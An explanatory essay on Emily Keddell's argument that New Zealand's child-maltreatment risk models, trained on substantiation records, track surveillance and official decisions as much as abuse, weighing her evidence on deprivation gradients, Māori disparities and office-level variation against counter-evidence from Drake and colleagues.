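# Emily Keddell on surveillance bias and unreliable outcomes in child protection data

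## The New Zealand risk models and Keddell's argument against them

Emily Keddell is a professor of social work at the University of Otago, New Zealand, who studies how child protection workers make decisions. In the early 2010s the New Zealand government began work on a statistical model that would use official records to identify the children most likely to suffer abuse or neglect, so that services could reach their families early. Keddell objected that the child protection records behind the model document which families officials watched and what those officials decided, and are a poor guide to which children were actually abused. She argued that a model built on these records would repeat the inequities of the child protection system, above all for poor and Māori families.

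The main text is Keddell's *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, published in Policy Quarterly in 2016. Her *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) extends the argument to similar tools in the United States and Britain and adds questions about the rights of families. Both articles depend on a distinction between abuse and the official record of abuse.

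### From notification to substantiation

A case begins with a notification, when somebody tells the child protection agency that a child may be at risk. New Zealand now calls this a report of concern. In 2014 the agency was Child, Youth and Family, which Oranga Tamariki has since replaced. The Ministry of Social Development, which held the agency's records, described the next stages that year in *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children*. Staff first decide whether the notification needs further action. If it does, they may refer the family to a community service, investigate jointly with the police where someone alleges serious abuse or neglect, or assess the family's needs more broadly. After an investigation or an assessment, a social worker can record a substantiation, which is a finding that abuse or neglect occurred.

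Most notifications do not lead to a substantiated finding. Keddell reports 146,657 notifications and 19,623 substantiated findings in 2014, or about 13 findings for every 100 notifications.

Every stage has a threshold, the level of concern at which a professional reports, accepts or substantiates a case. A child enters the count of substantiated abuse only if somebody notices a possible problem, thinks it serious enough to report, and reports it to an agency that accepts the case and finds enough evidence. A child with no substantiation may be safe, or the process may have stopped at any of those points. It would be more useful to know the incidence of abuse, meaning how much occurs in a population whether or not anyone reports it.

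### Two models built on linked records

A predictive risk model turns linked government records into a risk score. Its builders take children whose records already cover several years and choose a recorded event to predict, called the outcome variable. Software then works out which earlier entries in the files (a parent's years on a welfare benefit, say) tend to go with that event, and gives each entry a weight. Applying these weights to a new baby's family gives the probability that the event will happen. The method is cheap to run because nobody interviews the parents or fills in a checklist, but it can use only what agencies happened to record. Databases don't record abuse itself, so the builders need a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, and both New Zealand teams chose substantiation.

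The first model came from the University of Auckland. The government had commissioned the university to study how prediction could help target early intervention, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children* page. In *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013) linked benefit records to child protection records for 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006. They started with 224 variables about the child, the main caregiver and any partner, then used a stepwise procedure to discard those that added too little, which left 132. The outcome was any substantiated neglect or emotional, physical or sexual abuse by age five.

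This model could score only children who had entered the benefit system before the age of two, but those children made up 83% of all children in the birth cohort with a substantiation by age five. The dispute is over whether abuse is concentrated in families on benefits or officials mostly see families on benefits.

Researchers inside the ministry built the second model to cover nearly all newborns. They published it first in the 2014 feasibility report and then in a journal article by Wilson and colleagues (2015), *Predictive Modeling*. They fitted it to children born in 2010 and checked it on children born in 2007, whose records ran to age five. New Zealand agencies share no single identity number, so the team matched people by name and date of birth across birth and death registrations, benefit records, child protection files and the prison service's records of parents' sentences. They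 left out health records because adding them hardly improved prediction.

The outcome this time was at least one substantiation by age two. The team also tried a narrower outcome, substantiated physical abuse or a hospital stay for injuries linked to maltreatment, but judged it unworkable because such events were too rare and the model performed worse. Neither team used ethnicity as a predictor, and both found that it added very little once the other variables were included.

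Three predictors dominated across 16 versions of the second model:

- other children in the family had been in contact with care and protection services in the previous five years;
- the mother or main benefit recipient had spent a long time on a benefit over the same period;
- a parent or caregiver had been in contact with care and protection services as a child.

Keddell's 2016 article describes the first of these as the substantiation of other children in the family. The ministry's variable was wider, since it also included contact that did not lead to a finding. If anything, the difference helps Keddell's case. Two of the three strongest predictors measure a family's earlier dealings with the agency whose later decision the model is supposed to predict.

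The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive modelling questions and answers* sets out three possible uses of the model that officials put to their minister in November 2014. The first was early identification, in which the model would score every baby at birth and the details of those above a cut-off would go to a local team of professionals, who might offer the family support. The second was triage, in which a score would help intake staff sort the notifications they receive. The third was planning, in which the model would help identify neighbourhoods that need more services.

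Scoring at birth stalled almost at once. An inter-agency working group, quoted by Keddell, found no "sufficient certainty" that the benefits would outweigh the significant risks, and wanted to wait until services could respond properly to the children referred. Officials still hoped to test the predictions with a two-year observational study, which would score some 60,000 newborns and follow what happened to them. Anne Tolley, the incoming minister, understood this as a plan to leave high-risk children without help and see whether the predictions came true. She wrote on the briefing paper, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and stopped the study. Ballantyne's *Not on My Watch!* (2021) dates the decision to November 2014 and its announcement to July 2015.

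*Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022) makes clear that the ministry had never intended to withhold services. Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model, protested that the children would have received the same services with or without the study. Keddell's objection to the data therefore had little to do with the cancellation. She even thought the cancellation was a loss, because the study could have established whether families with high scores were already getting services. Work on triage continued, and VINE, a family violence information service, reported tests of the model as an aid to social workers at intake in a news item, *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*.

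### Who gets reported, and what officials decide

Keddell argues first that many abused children never come to the agency's attention, while other families are watched so closely that even minor incidents are recorded. Parents who receive a benefit, have dealings with the courts or rely on charities meet far more people who might notify the agency. In a 2015 post on the blog Reimagining Social Work, Keddell called this distortion "visibility bias", more commonly known as surveillance bias, and gave the example of children at schools in poorer areas that have their own social workers.

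Missing cases would do less damage if they were spread evenly across the population. Keddell accepts in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* that a model would then overlook many children, but those it identified would still be a fair cross-section. Her argument therefore depends on detection differing between groups, not just on most abuse going unrecorded. Her evidence that detection differs comes largely from overseas comparisons of official records with self-reports or incidence surveys, since New Zealand has no national incidence study.

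The ministry's own report contains a good example of how much administrative changes can affect the count. At one point the police began notifying the agency about every child present at a family violence incident they attended, and substantiated findings of emotional abuse rose. From July 2010, police referrals that needed no further action no longer counted as notifications, and the rise levelled off. Living with violence harms children, so the higher count may well have been closer to the truth. But a model fitted to data from either period would have reflected police procedure at the time as well as what was happening in homes.

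Reported families are also a mixed group. Professionals sometimes notify the agency because they have nowhere else to send a family in trouble, and most of the families they report have serious needs but no child in immediate danger. Only 30% of the substantiated findings in 2014 concerned physical or sexual abuse; the rest were for emotional abuse or neglect, which are more loosely defined. Keddell suspects that when a model combines all these cases, the real risk factors for each kind of abuse cancel out and leave contact with agencies as the main signal. This is plausible, but the 2016 article does not test it.

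Even if every family were equally likely to be reported, the outcome variable would still depend on somebody's judgement. A social worker has to decide yes or no whether a distracted parent's lapse amounts to neglect, and the answer is often less clear than whether a patient died within five years. Keddell relies here on a framework called the decision-making ecology, in which the facts of the case are one of several influences on the decision. Others are the worker's attitude to removing children from their parents, the culture of the office, and the agency's resources. An agency that can help a family without a formal finding has less reason to make one. In the second New Zealand model, the local office remained a useful predictor after the software had allowed for the other variables.

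The model builders had acknowledged bias in who gets notified. Keddell replies that this does not address variation in social workers' later decisions. Her reply is fair, but that variation is inequitable only where thresholds differ systematically by class, ethnicity or place. If social workers were inconsistent at random, the scores would be less accurate, but no particular group would be disadvantaged.

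### How past contact becomes future risk

Keddell's most distinctive argument is about the predictors. Keddell does not deny that a sibling's history with the agency predicts a new baby's substantiation partly because a parent who neglected one child may neglect the next. But the agency's own routines also connect the two events, Keddell argues, so the statistical link between them is stronger than the link between one episode of abuse and another.

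Alerts on newborns are the clearest case. The agency's computer system flagged babies born to mothers whose earlier children had been removed or had a substantiation recorded. Staff also monitored pregnant women who had been in care themselves or had convictions for offences against children. If the agency removed such a baby at birth, a social worker was likely to record a new substantiation to support the removal. In the data, the later finding looks like independent confirmation of the earlier one, but the decision about the baby grew out of the decision about the older child. A family with no history could treat a newborn the same way without being monitored.

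An earlier finding can also make another more likely by affecting the social worker's judgement in two ways. Many clinical definitions of abuse give weight to chronic patterns, so a worker who knows of past findings may see a borderline incident as part of one. An earlier finding also raises the personal stakes of a wrong decision, so a cautious worker substantiates the new allegation. The limitations listed in the ministry's report include the similar possibility that workers more readily classify an event as maltreatment when the family already has a history.

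Keddell borrows the term "ratcheting" from the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt to describe how this compounds over time. If an agency uses a model and refits it every year on new records, families with high scores get more attention, that attention turns up more incidents, and the new records appear to justify the scores. Among families with low scores, unreported abuse appears in the data as no abuse, so the next version of the model is fitted as if the low scores were correct. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* stresses the errors among low-scoring families because they leave no record that anyone could use to correct them. The New Zealand birth model never went into service, so the loop is a prediction for that model, but the newborn alerts were already operating when the historical records were made.

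In the 2019 article, Keddell also uses the health records as evidence. Poor mental health and substance abuse are well-known risk factors, so if adding data about them did not improve the predictions, Keddell reasons, the model may have been tracking surveillance instead of abuse. This argument is weaker, because the result would also be expected if benefit and child protection records already contained much of the same information. The ministry found that health data greatly improved its mental health marker taken alone but added almost nothing to the full model.

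### Inequity with an objective look

If the records are skewed by who was seen, what officials decided and what they already knew, a model that predicts them accurately reproduces the skew. On this view, leaving ethnicity out of the model offers little protection. A parent's childhood contact with the agency can stand in for ethnicity, because Māori children were over-represented in that contact a generation ago. A ministerial inquiry at the time blamed cultural racism in the welfare system.

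The ministry's figures give this some support, and they show a larger skew in the model's scores than in the records. Māori children made up 61% of those with a substantiated finding by age two, where ethnicity was known, and 69% of the 3,000 children with the highest scores. Children in families on benefits made up 79% of the first group and 92% of the second, and children from families where other children had been in contact with care and protection services made up 35% and 60%. The ministry proposed separate models for Māori and other children, with referrals in proportion to each group's share of known maltreatment, and reported no notable loss of accuracy in tests. This would stop the model from adding to the disparity in the records but would not reduce the disparity already there.

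Vaithianathan and colleagues argued that a computed score with one common threshold would reduce the influence of preconceptions, because clinicians who cannot weigh dozens of factors fall back on rules of thumb, which may themselves be biased. Keddell accepts that human decisions can also be arbitrary and biased, but argues in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* that a consistent procedure can be consistently skewed, and that a number gives existing disparities a "veneer of objectivity". Keddell adds that practitioners tend to treat a score as solid knowledge, so a high score may lead to more intrusion than a family's situation warrants, and a low one may lead staff to overlook a child in danger.

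The amount of harm depends on what an agency does in response to the score. The ministry intended the score to lead to offers of support, and its report advised combining the model with professional judgement. An unnecessary offer of a home visit harms a family far less than an unnecessary investigation. Keddell accepts this but thinks the label itself carries stigma, which also worried the team behind the first model. The team also asked, but did not settle, whether an agency should watch a high-scoring family more closely if the family turned down voluntary help.

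### An invented example

A made-up example shows how a model can fit the records perfectly and still get the risk of abuse wrong. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 children, A and B, and adults abuse 100 children in each. Teachers, caseworkers and police officers notice more of the abuse in group A, so 60 of its abused children end up with a substantiation, compared with 20 in group B. A model that fits these records perfectly gives children in A a risk of 6% and children in B a risk of 2%. It rates group A as three times as risky, though the true risk is 10% in both.

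In another version of the example, adults abuse 200 children in group A, and the agency detects 30% of them. In group B, adults abuse 100 children, and the agency detects 20%. The files again contain 60 cases from A and 20 from B. This time children in A are at greater risk, but their risk is twice as high, not three times. The model's ratio would be exactly right if adults abused 300 children in A and 100 in B, and the agency detected 20% in both groups.

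| Invented case | Abused in A | Detected in A | Abused in B | Detected in B | Recorded cases, A and B | True risk in A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal abuse, unequal detection | 100 | 60% | 100 | 20% | 60 and 20 | 1 to 1 |
| Both unequal | 200 | 30% | 100 | 20% | 60 and 20 | 2 to 1 |
| Unequal abuse, equal detection | 300 | 20% | 100 | 20% | 60 and 20 | 3 to 1 |

Leaving false findings aside, the recorded rate of abuse is its incidence multiplied by the rate of detection. The threefold gap in the files could therefore come from a threefold gap in detection alone, a threefold gap in abuse alone, or a twofold gap in abuse combined with a 1.5-fold gap in detection. Nobody can tell which from the records, and more records of the same kind would not help. Developers usually test a model on data they have held back (30% in both New Zealand studies), but this would not help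 either, because the held-back records depend on detection in the same way. The ministry's researchers said they could not assess the model's true accuracy because much abuse goes undetected.

Keddell's position in the 2016 article fits the middle row, not the first. She accepts that poverty raises the risk of abuse by putting strain on parents, especially in communities with few resources, but argues that child protection data overstate the difference. The ministry's report also fits the middle row. It attributed the over-representation of Māori children and children from poor communities "to a large extent" to a higher incidence of risk factors, and allowed that surveillance might explain part of it. Keddell and the ministry disagree about how much of the over-representation comes from higher risk and how much from surveillance, and about what an agency may do to a particular family while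 that is unknown.

Keddell favours using the models at the neighbourhood level, which would direct services to areas of high need without singling out individual parents. Area totals come from the same files, so a closely watched district could still look more dangerous than it is. That mistake would probably lead to an extra family service in a poor suburb, which Keddell would want there anyway.

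## Do the records show abuse or surveillance?

Contact with the child protection agency in New Zealand rises steeply with poverty. In *Child Protection Inequalities in New Zealand*, Davie, Keddell and Barson (2020) used linked government records for 1,016,928 children under 17 living there in 2013–14. They ranked each child's neighbourhood on a deprivation index derived from the census. Of these children, 13,851 had at least one substantiation. The rate in the most deprived fifth of areas was 13.1 times the rate in the least deprived fifth (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 14.4). The ratio was 18 for family group conferences, which are formal meetings where relatives plan how to keep a child safe, and 6.5 for foster care.

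Researchers call this pattern a social gradient. The University of Otago (2019) said when it announced the findings that the chance of contact rose with every step in deprivation. The gradient for foster care was about twice as steep as in England, where children in the most deprived fifth of areas were nearly three times as likely to be in care.

Keddell's later texts compare the most and least deprived tenths of areas, which gives larger ratios, but their figures for family group conferences differ. The ratio is 35 in *Don’t give them a reason*, a post on Reimagining Social Work, and 18 in Keddell's *Mechanisms of Inequity* (2022). The higher figure is more plausible because the other two ratios grow by about half when tenths replace fifths. The 18 is the same as the ratio for fifths, so it may be a mistake.

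| Rate in the most deprived areas relative to the least deprived | By fifths, Davie and colleagues | By tenths, Reimagining Social Work | By tenths, *Mechanisms of Inequity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | 13.1 | not given | 21 |
| Family group conference | 18.0 | 35 | 18 |
| Foster care | 6.5 | 10 | 9.4 |

A gradient cannot separate need from bias, however steep it is, because more abuse and more detection look the same in the records. Keddell accepts in the blog post that some of the gap is real, because hospital admissions for physical abuse also rise with deprivation and depend less on surveillance.

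Regional differences offer a partial test. *The social gradient in CSC* (Nuffield Foundation, 2021), by researchers at Kingston University, describes an "inverse intervention effect" in England, where less deprived local authorities tend to intervene more. A child in a poor neighbourhood is more likely to enter the system if the surrounding district is well off. Webb, Bywaters and colleagues found in *Untangling child welfare inequalities* (2020) that the English pattern held after they controlled for other differences between areas and populations. The evidence in New Zealand was limited and strongest for foster care. Among children in similarly deprived neighbourhoods there, those in less deprived regions were placed at almost twice the rate.

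Something besides neighbourhood poverty therefore affects who goes into care. Richer regions may have more child protection staff for each poor child, or poorer regions may have more services that keep families together. But this evidence is mostly about placement, which is decided after substantiation, the outcome the New Zealand models predicted.

### Official records and people's own accounts

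Researchers can look beyond the gradient by asking people whether they suffered abuse and then checking for an official record. Swahn, Whitaker and colleagues (2006), in *Concordance Between Self-Reported Maltreatment and Court Records of Abuse or Neglect*, did this with 1,829 newly detained young people aged 10 to 18 at a juvenile detention centre in Chicago. Interviewers asked them in private about punishments from parents or other carers and any resulting injuries, and then the team checked the county court's child protection records. Only 16.6% of those who reported any maltreatment, and only 25.1% of those who said they had needed medical treatment, had a court record of abuse or neglect.

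The gap between reported abuse and court records varied between ethnic groups. In *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, Keddell writes that 86% of white youths reported abuse and 12% had a court record. The figures were 83% and 19% for African Americans, and 79% and 7% for Hispanic youths. Among those who reported maltreatment, the adjusted odds of having a court record were 2.12 times as high for African Americans as for white youths, though the confidence interval was wide (1.23 to 3.63).

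This is good evidence that detection can be uneven, but it does not show that officials watch every minority more closely, since Hispanic youths had the fewest records. A court record also comes several decisions after a notification, so the difference could have arisen with reporters, social workers or judges. Detained youths are also an unusual group. If the police detained white youths only after more serious trouble, white detainees may have come from harsher homes than other white youths. Rates of abuse could then be similar among detainees but differ among youths outside detention.

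People's own accounts are also an imperfect measure. *Concordance between adolescent reports of childhood abuse* compared at-risk American adolescents' accounts with agency records. The adolescents reported physical, sexual and psychological abuse at four to six times the recorded rates, but many did not mention abuse that the agency had documented.

Keddell makes a similar comparison for New Zealand. Among children born in 1998, 10% had a substantiation, while researchers in the long-running Dunedin study judged that 10% of their cohort, born in 1972 and 1973, had definitely suffered abuse and a further 27% probably had. Keddell points out that counting only half of the probable cases would still give 23%. But the cohorts were born a generation apart, so the comparison can't separate gaps in detection from changes in how parents treated children. It also doesn't show whether the missing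 cases came from rich or poor families, which Keddell's argument depends on.

Widom, Czaja and DuMont (2015) studied whether a family's history attracts attention by following adults whom courts had recognised as victims of childhood abuse or neglect, along with a matched comparison group. According to *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017), the adults with a history of maltreatment had 2.53 times the comparison group's odds of being reported for maltreating their own children, but the two groups' own accounts differed only on neglect, for which the odds were 1.83 times as high. In an interview with NICHD, the US institute for child health research, Widom said that a family with a history may receive more scrutiny and services, and so meet more people who are obliged to report concerns.

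This matters for the New Zealand models because a parent's own childhood contact with the agency was one of the strongest predictors. But parents have reasons to hide abuse, and the children of maltreated parents themselves reported more neglect and sexual abuse than the comparison children. Surveillance may therefore explain part of the difference in official reports, but some of it seems to reflect real maltreatment.

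Mumpower (2010) compared referrals to American agencies with estimates of how much abuse occurred. According to Keddell, Black children had higher rates of unsubstantiated referrals, substantiated referrals, and abuse that was not referred. Keddell concludes that referrals were less accurate for Black children, and that being referred more often partly explained their higher rate of recorded abuse.

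The same result also implies that abuse was more common among Black children, assuming that substantiated cases were real. Every abused child is either detected or missed, so if both numbers are higher per thousand children, the total must be higher too. (The rates cannot be shares of abused children, because those shares add up to 100% and could not both be higher.) If the assumption holds, agencies more often investigated Black families without finding abuse and also more often failed to protect Black children.

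### Māori and Pasifika children

Without a national incidence study, researchers in New Zealand have to use indirect comparisons. Cram, Gulliver and colleagues (2015) compared Māori children's contact with the agency with other measures of poor outcomes, reasoning that the two should move together if contact simply reflected need. Keddell reports that they did not always move together, but that this had several possible explanations, including colonial history, the preventive health services available to Māori, and differences in cultural values.

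Neighbourhood poverty doesn't account for the whole disparity. *Mechanisms of Inequity* reports that in the most deprived areas, the rate of placement in care was 851 per 100,000 for Māori children and 616 for Pākehā (European-descended) children. In the least deprived areas, the rates were 350 and 78. The Māori rate was about 1.4 times the Pākehā rate in the most deprived areas and 4.5 times in the least deprived. These ratios are approximate because the article describes the Māori figures as covering fifths of the deprivation scale and the Pākehā figures as covering tenths. Māori families in well-off areas may also be poorer than their neighbours.

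Keddell also compares reports about family violence with survey evidence on partner violence. In 2019, the rate of police family-violence reports that the agency accepted was 8.5 times as high for Māori as for people who were neither Māori nor Pacific. A population study had found that Māori women's odds of being injured by a partner were 2.98 times those of other women. Keddell concludes that a higher incidence of violence is unlikely to explain such a large disparity in reports.

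The 8.5 and the 2.98 are not directly comparable. The 8.5 is an unadjusted ratio of rates, while the study behind the 2.98 adjusted for socioeconomic status, which removes any part of the difference that comes from poverty. Without that adjustment, the difference in injuries could well be larger. Reports about children also may not rise in proportion to injuries among women, for instance if one group has more children per household.

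Keddell also suggests that the agency raised its threshold for accepting reports. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of family-violence reports it accepted from the police fell from 57,489 to 5,461, while the disparity for Māori grew from 6.4 to 8.5 times. If violence against Māori women is more often severe, a higher threshold could increase the disparity without any bias. Suppose that 20% of one group and 10% of another experience at least moderate violence, and that 4% and 1% experience severe violence. An agency that accepts all these cases will record a twofold difference, and one that accepts only severe cases will record a fourfold difference. This could explain why the disparity grew, but it was already 6.4 times in 2010, when the agency accepted ten times as many reports.

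Another survey finding in the same article counts against one possible source of surveillance bias, ethnic differences in who tells the police about partner violence. Only 12% of women who had experienced such violence had talked to the police about it, and ethnicity made no difference to whether they had. The seriousness of the violence was a better predictor.

Surveillance might also concentrate on particular families. Keddell and Hyslop found that practitioners often spoke of "famous families", many of them Māori, whom the local office had dealt with for generations. A surname or a known family connection could be enough for the agency to respond more strongly. Comparisons between whole ethnic groups would understate the effect on these families, because they average it over many families who are not being watched. The interviews do not show how common this extra scrutiny is.

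The results for Pasifika children are mixed. Kokaua and colleagues (2024) compared Pasifika children with children who were neither Māori nor Pasifika, using data on almost 800,000 children in total. Scimex's summary, *Measuring child protection inequalities for Pasifika children in NZ*, reports that Pasifika children were 25% more likely to enter care, but their rates were lower for some outcomes and at some levels of deprivation. Many Pasifika families live in highly deprived areas, so if poverty or the surveillance of poor areas alone determined contact with child protection, their rates should be higher throughout.

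### The case that surveillance bias is small

Brett Drake and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis raised the main objection to the surveillance argument. Drake, Jolley and colleagues (2011) compared explanations for the over-representation of Black children in American child protection data. They concluded that bias in the system was not a major cause, and that the best remedy was to reduce the underlying risks Black families face.

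In a 2017 paper on surveillance, Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim examined other researchers' claim that contact with services inflated reports by 50% or more. Those researchers had used the claim to explain why home-visiting programmes often failed to reduce official reports of abuse. Drake and colleagues traced the figure to two small trials. In one, the agency received reports on 5 of 67 visited families and 1 of 44 families who were not visited. Three of the five reports on visited families arose from the visitors' concerns.

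In their own test, extra reports caused by services should come from the people who provide those services, mainly mental health and social service workers. These workers must also be the only people who reported the child, since a child whom a neighbour reports anyway is not an extra case. If surveillance raised repeat reports by 50%, from 100 to 150, reports made only by these workers would have to make up at least a third of the new total.

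The team followed 825,763 children in 44 states for three years after a first report. About 32% had another report, but only 8% of those children had repeat reports that all came from mental health or social service workers. In the 35 states with usable data on services, this share was 9.0% among children who had received services and 7.4% among those who had not. From this difference, the team estimated that surveillance increased repeat reports in the served group by 4.5% at three months and 1.8% at three years. Chaffin and Bard had earlier estimated the effect at no more than about 6%.

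These results rule out a 50% increase in repeat reports from this source. But Keddell is concerned with surveillance that begins before a first report, and every child in the American sample had already been reported. Drake and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the conclusion would change only if service providers made a far higher share of first reports.

Keddell also includes the police, courts and schools among those who watch families. According to *Family Surveillance* (2019), the police make about a fifth of the reports that American agencies investigate, often after minor encounters, and police contact is unevenly distributed. Drake and colleagues looked at professionals of every kind. Among re-reported children, just under 40% had repeat reports only from professionals, whether or not their families had received services. Drake and colleagues think it implausible that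 nearly all of these reports were due to surveillance. Their view is reasonable, but comparing families with and without services would not detect extra police attention to a neighbourhood, because that attention would affect both groups.

Their data allow a rough check on first reports. Professionals made 52% of first reports in the 44 states. Even if all of those reports were due to surveillance, surveillance would have only slightly more than doubled the total. In a separate sample from a Midwestern city, professionals made 40% of first reports about poor children and 42% of those about other children. If professional surveillance were greatly inflating reports about poor families, professionals should make a larger share of the reports about poor children. Neighbours may also watch poor families more closely, which would hide the effect, and New Zealand may differ. Still, professional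 surveillance alone is unlikely to produce anything close to a thirteenfold gap.

The evidence against surveillance across generations is weaker. Drake and colleagues examined 781 young mothers, only about 120 of whom were reported for maltreating their own children. Overall, professionals did not make a larger share of the reports about mothers with a childhood history of child welfare involvement. But mental health and social service workers made between 22% and 31% of the reports about mothers who had received child welfare services as children, compared with about 10% for the other mothers. Surveillance would produce this pattern, although the numbers are very small and some of the mothers were still in the child welfare system when they gave birth.

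Drake and colleagues also question how surveillance could last into the next generation, since an agency does not report families to itself. This argument is less convincing in New Zealand, where the agency's own computer system flagged the babies of some mothers the agency already knew.

### Risk, bias and "instrumental bias"

Keddell's later work treats higher risk and bias as joint causes of disparities. *Mechanisms of Inequity* builds on what Feely and Bosk call a structural risk perspective, in which poverty and racism increase the risk of harm to children and biased decisions then widen the disparities. Keddell argues that blaming only one cause limits the response. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, reached a similar conclusion about disparities for Māori children.

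Keddell adds a third cause, "instrumental bias", which comes from the way an institution works and can occur without prejudiced social workers or a higher rate of abuse. For example, Canadian research linked disparities for Indigenous children to the availability of culturally appropriate preventive services. A worker who knows that no suitable service exists may accept a case that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

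Another example is guidance on "cumulative harm", which encouraged New Zealand social workers to count earlier police callouts for family violence as a sign of danger. Most such violence never reaches the police, so two children who live with the same amount of it could have very different files. Workers may also treat a mother's cooperation with the police as a sign that her children are safe, but Māori women may have good reasons to distrust the police, and leaving a violent partner can be dangerous.

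Legal definitions can have a similar effect. From July 2019, New Zealand law allowed "serious harm" to include exposure to family violence and the combined effect of incidents that were not serious enough on their own. Keddell argues that broad definitions leave more room for bias, because people disagree most about borderline cases.

Changes over time support the view that official action can rise or fall without a matching change in harm. In *Harm, care and babies*, Keddell found that the number of children in care rose while hospital admissions for physical abuse steadily fell. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of Māori children entering care halved amid public inquiries and calls to reform the system. Abuse is unlikely to have halved in three years. However, these figures concern care, and substantiation may not have changed in the same way.

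In a 2020 essay, *The case for an inequalities perspective in child protection*, Keddell argues that attention to inequalities in policymaking could reduce the number of children who enter the system. Reducing poverty and improving decisions could both help, even if no one knows exactly how much of the disparity comes from bias. Correcting the data for a predictive model requires knowing that amount, but Keddell describes the 2022 account as tentative and does not estimate how much each cause contributes.

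## How consistent are decisions to report and substantiate?

Two families with similar problems may get different decisions because they live in different towns. In the 2016 article, Keddell compared how often seven regions substantiated notifications that staff had marked for further action. The rate in 2014 ranged from 26% in Canterbury to 50% in Midlands, which includes the Bay of Plenty. In 2010, the rates in these two regions were 26% and 51%. Only Te Tai Tokerau, in the north, changed by more than two percentage points between those years, falling from 42% to 36%.

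Rates at individual offices varied even more, from 16.2% in Timaru to 54.1% in Taumarunui. The national rate of about 13% is lower than any of these, presumably because it also includes notifications that staff closed without further action.

Keddell takes the stable regional rates as a sign that local thresholds and habits matter more than the facts of each case. Stability makes chance an unlikely explanation for differences between whole regions. But poverty, drug use and the supply of family services also change slowly, so a region with more serious cases would have a steadily high rate too.

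The rate of substantiation also depends on which cases people report in the first place. Keddell gives figures for three places in 2014:

| Place | Children notified | Substantiated, of those notified | Substantiated, of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ōtara | 4.7% | 45.3% | 2.1% |
| Wairoa | 11.3% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Clendon | 9.4% | 37.6% | 3.6% |

Ōtara, a suburb in south Auckland, and Wairoa, a rural district on the east coast, had similar rates of substantiated abuse or neglect but different rates of notification. For every 1,000 children in Ōtara, the agency received notifications about 47 and substantiated abuse or neglect for 21. In Wairoa, the numbers were 113 and 20. If the Wairoa office had substantiated abuse or neglect for the same share of notified children as Ōtara, its rate would have been 51 per 1,000.

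Abuse may have been equally common in both places, but people in Wairoa reported milder concerns and the office filtered them out. Substantiations would then be a fair basis for comparing the two places, but notifications would not. Alternatively, abuse may have been more common in Wairoa, and a busy office substantiated less of it. *Mechanisms of Inequity* notes that an agency overwhelmed with notifications may accept a smaller share of them. In that case, the matching substantiation totals would hide a real difference in abuse.

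Sudden changes are harder to explain by differences in need. Between July 2013 and March 2014, the agency made 7,992 findings of emotional abuse and 3,510 of neglect. In the same months a year later, it made 6,326 and 2,695. Notifications held steady, and so did findings of other kinds of abuse. It is more likely that social workers had become less willing to substantiate borderline cases than that emotional abuse and neglect themselves had fallen by more than a fifth in one year.

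This matters for the ministry's model of newborns. According to the technical companion to *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children*, 1,750 children born in 2010 had a substantiation by age two, but only 683 did when the researchers left out emotional abuse. About 61% of the children with the outcome therefore had it only because of a finding of emotional abuse, one of the two categories where the agency's practice later shifted.

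### The local office as a predictor

The ministry's model also offers a way to compare offices while allowing for differences between families. Its software added variables one at a time, starting with the most useful, and kept only those that still helped prediction alongside the others. The local office was the fourth variable added. Keddell argues that something about the offices themselves must influence substantiation, since if the offices differed only because some areas had riskier families, the office variable would have dropped out once the model included the other markers of risk.

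Keddell's 2016 article ranks the variable fourth of 13, and her article *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* ranks it fourth of 15. The totals differ because the researchers considered 15 variables and the software kept 13, according to the technical companion.

In the main report of *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children*, the office's rank of fifth is an average over only the versions of the model that kept it as a variable. The 2016 article gives this as its rank across all 16 versions, but eight of them dropped the office, including those for children born in 2007 and 2008. A lasting office culture should have affected the results for those years too.

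Even in the 2010 version, adding the office as a variable slightly increased the model's errors on the held-back data, and the researchers found that predictions were about as good without any local variable. Much of the association also seems to have come from one office, Whakatāne. The ministry estimated that the odds of a substantiation there were 5.6 times those in Whangārei, the comparison office, after allowing for the other variables. No other office had odds more than 2.1 times Whangārei's.

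The main weakness in Keddell's inference is that the model could allow only for what the databases contained. They lacked information such as whether a mother had bonded with her baby or whether a supportive adult was nearby. If these varied between areas, the office would still be a useful predictor even if every social worker applied the same threshold. The ministry had added the office after reviewers complained that the model neglected local conditions. The ministry intended it to cover deprivation, the density of alcohol outlets, social norms and the availability of services, as well as differences in how offices made decisions.

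Two further results favour Keddell's explanation. First, the researchers replaced the office with three measures of its area: how deprived it was, how many of its children were reported, and how many of those children the office investigated. Of these, the software kept only the investigation rate. However, each measure only sorted areas into low, medium and high, and the investigation rate was among the last variables to enter the model.

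Second, the office dropped out of the version that predicted notifications, which had almost three times as many recorded outcomes. Unmeasured need should affect both notifications and substantiations, whereas an office's own threshold should mainly affect the later decision. The office also dropped out when the researchers excluded emotional abuse. That would fit with offices differing mostly over emotional abuse, the vaguest category, although having fewer cases would also make a difference between offices harder to detect.

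The ministry warned that this method of choosing variables can be unstable, so none of these results is decisive. Local practice probably explains part of the variation between offices, but the model cannot show how much.

### Why offices might differ

Two workers can agree about what happened in a family and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold for a finding. In the decision-making ecology framework, these differences arise from the workers, their organisation and wider conditions such as government policy.

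Keddell cites Font and Maguire-Jack (2015), who found that American agencies were less likely to substantiate reports when they could offer services without doing so and worked closely with other institutions. Where help depends on substantiation, a substantiated case may partly reflect a family's need for a service. Gillingham (2015) adds that agencies substantiate some cases for reasons other than abuse, such as a child's behavioural problems or having nobody to care for them.

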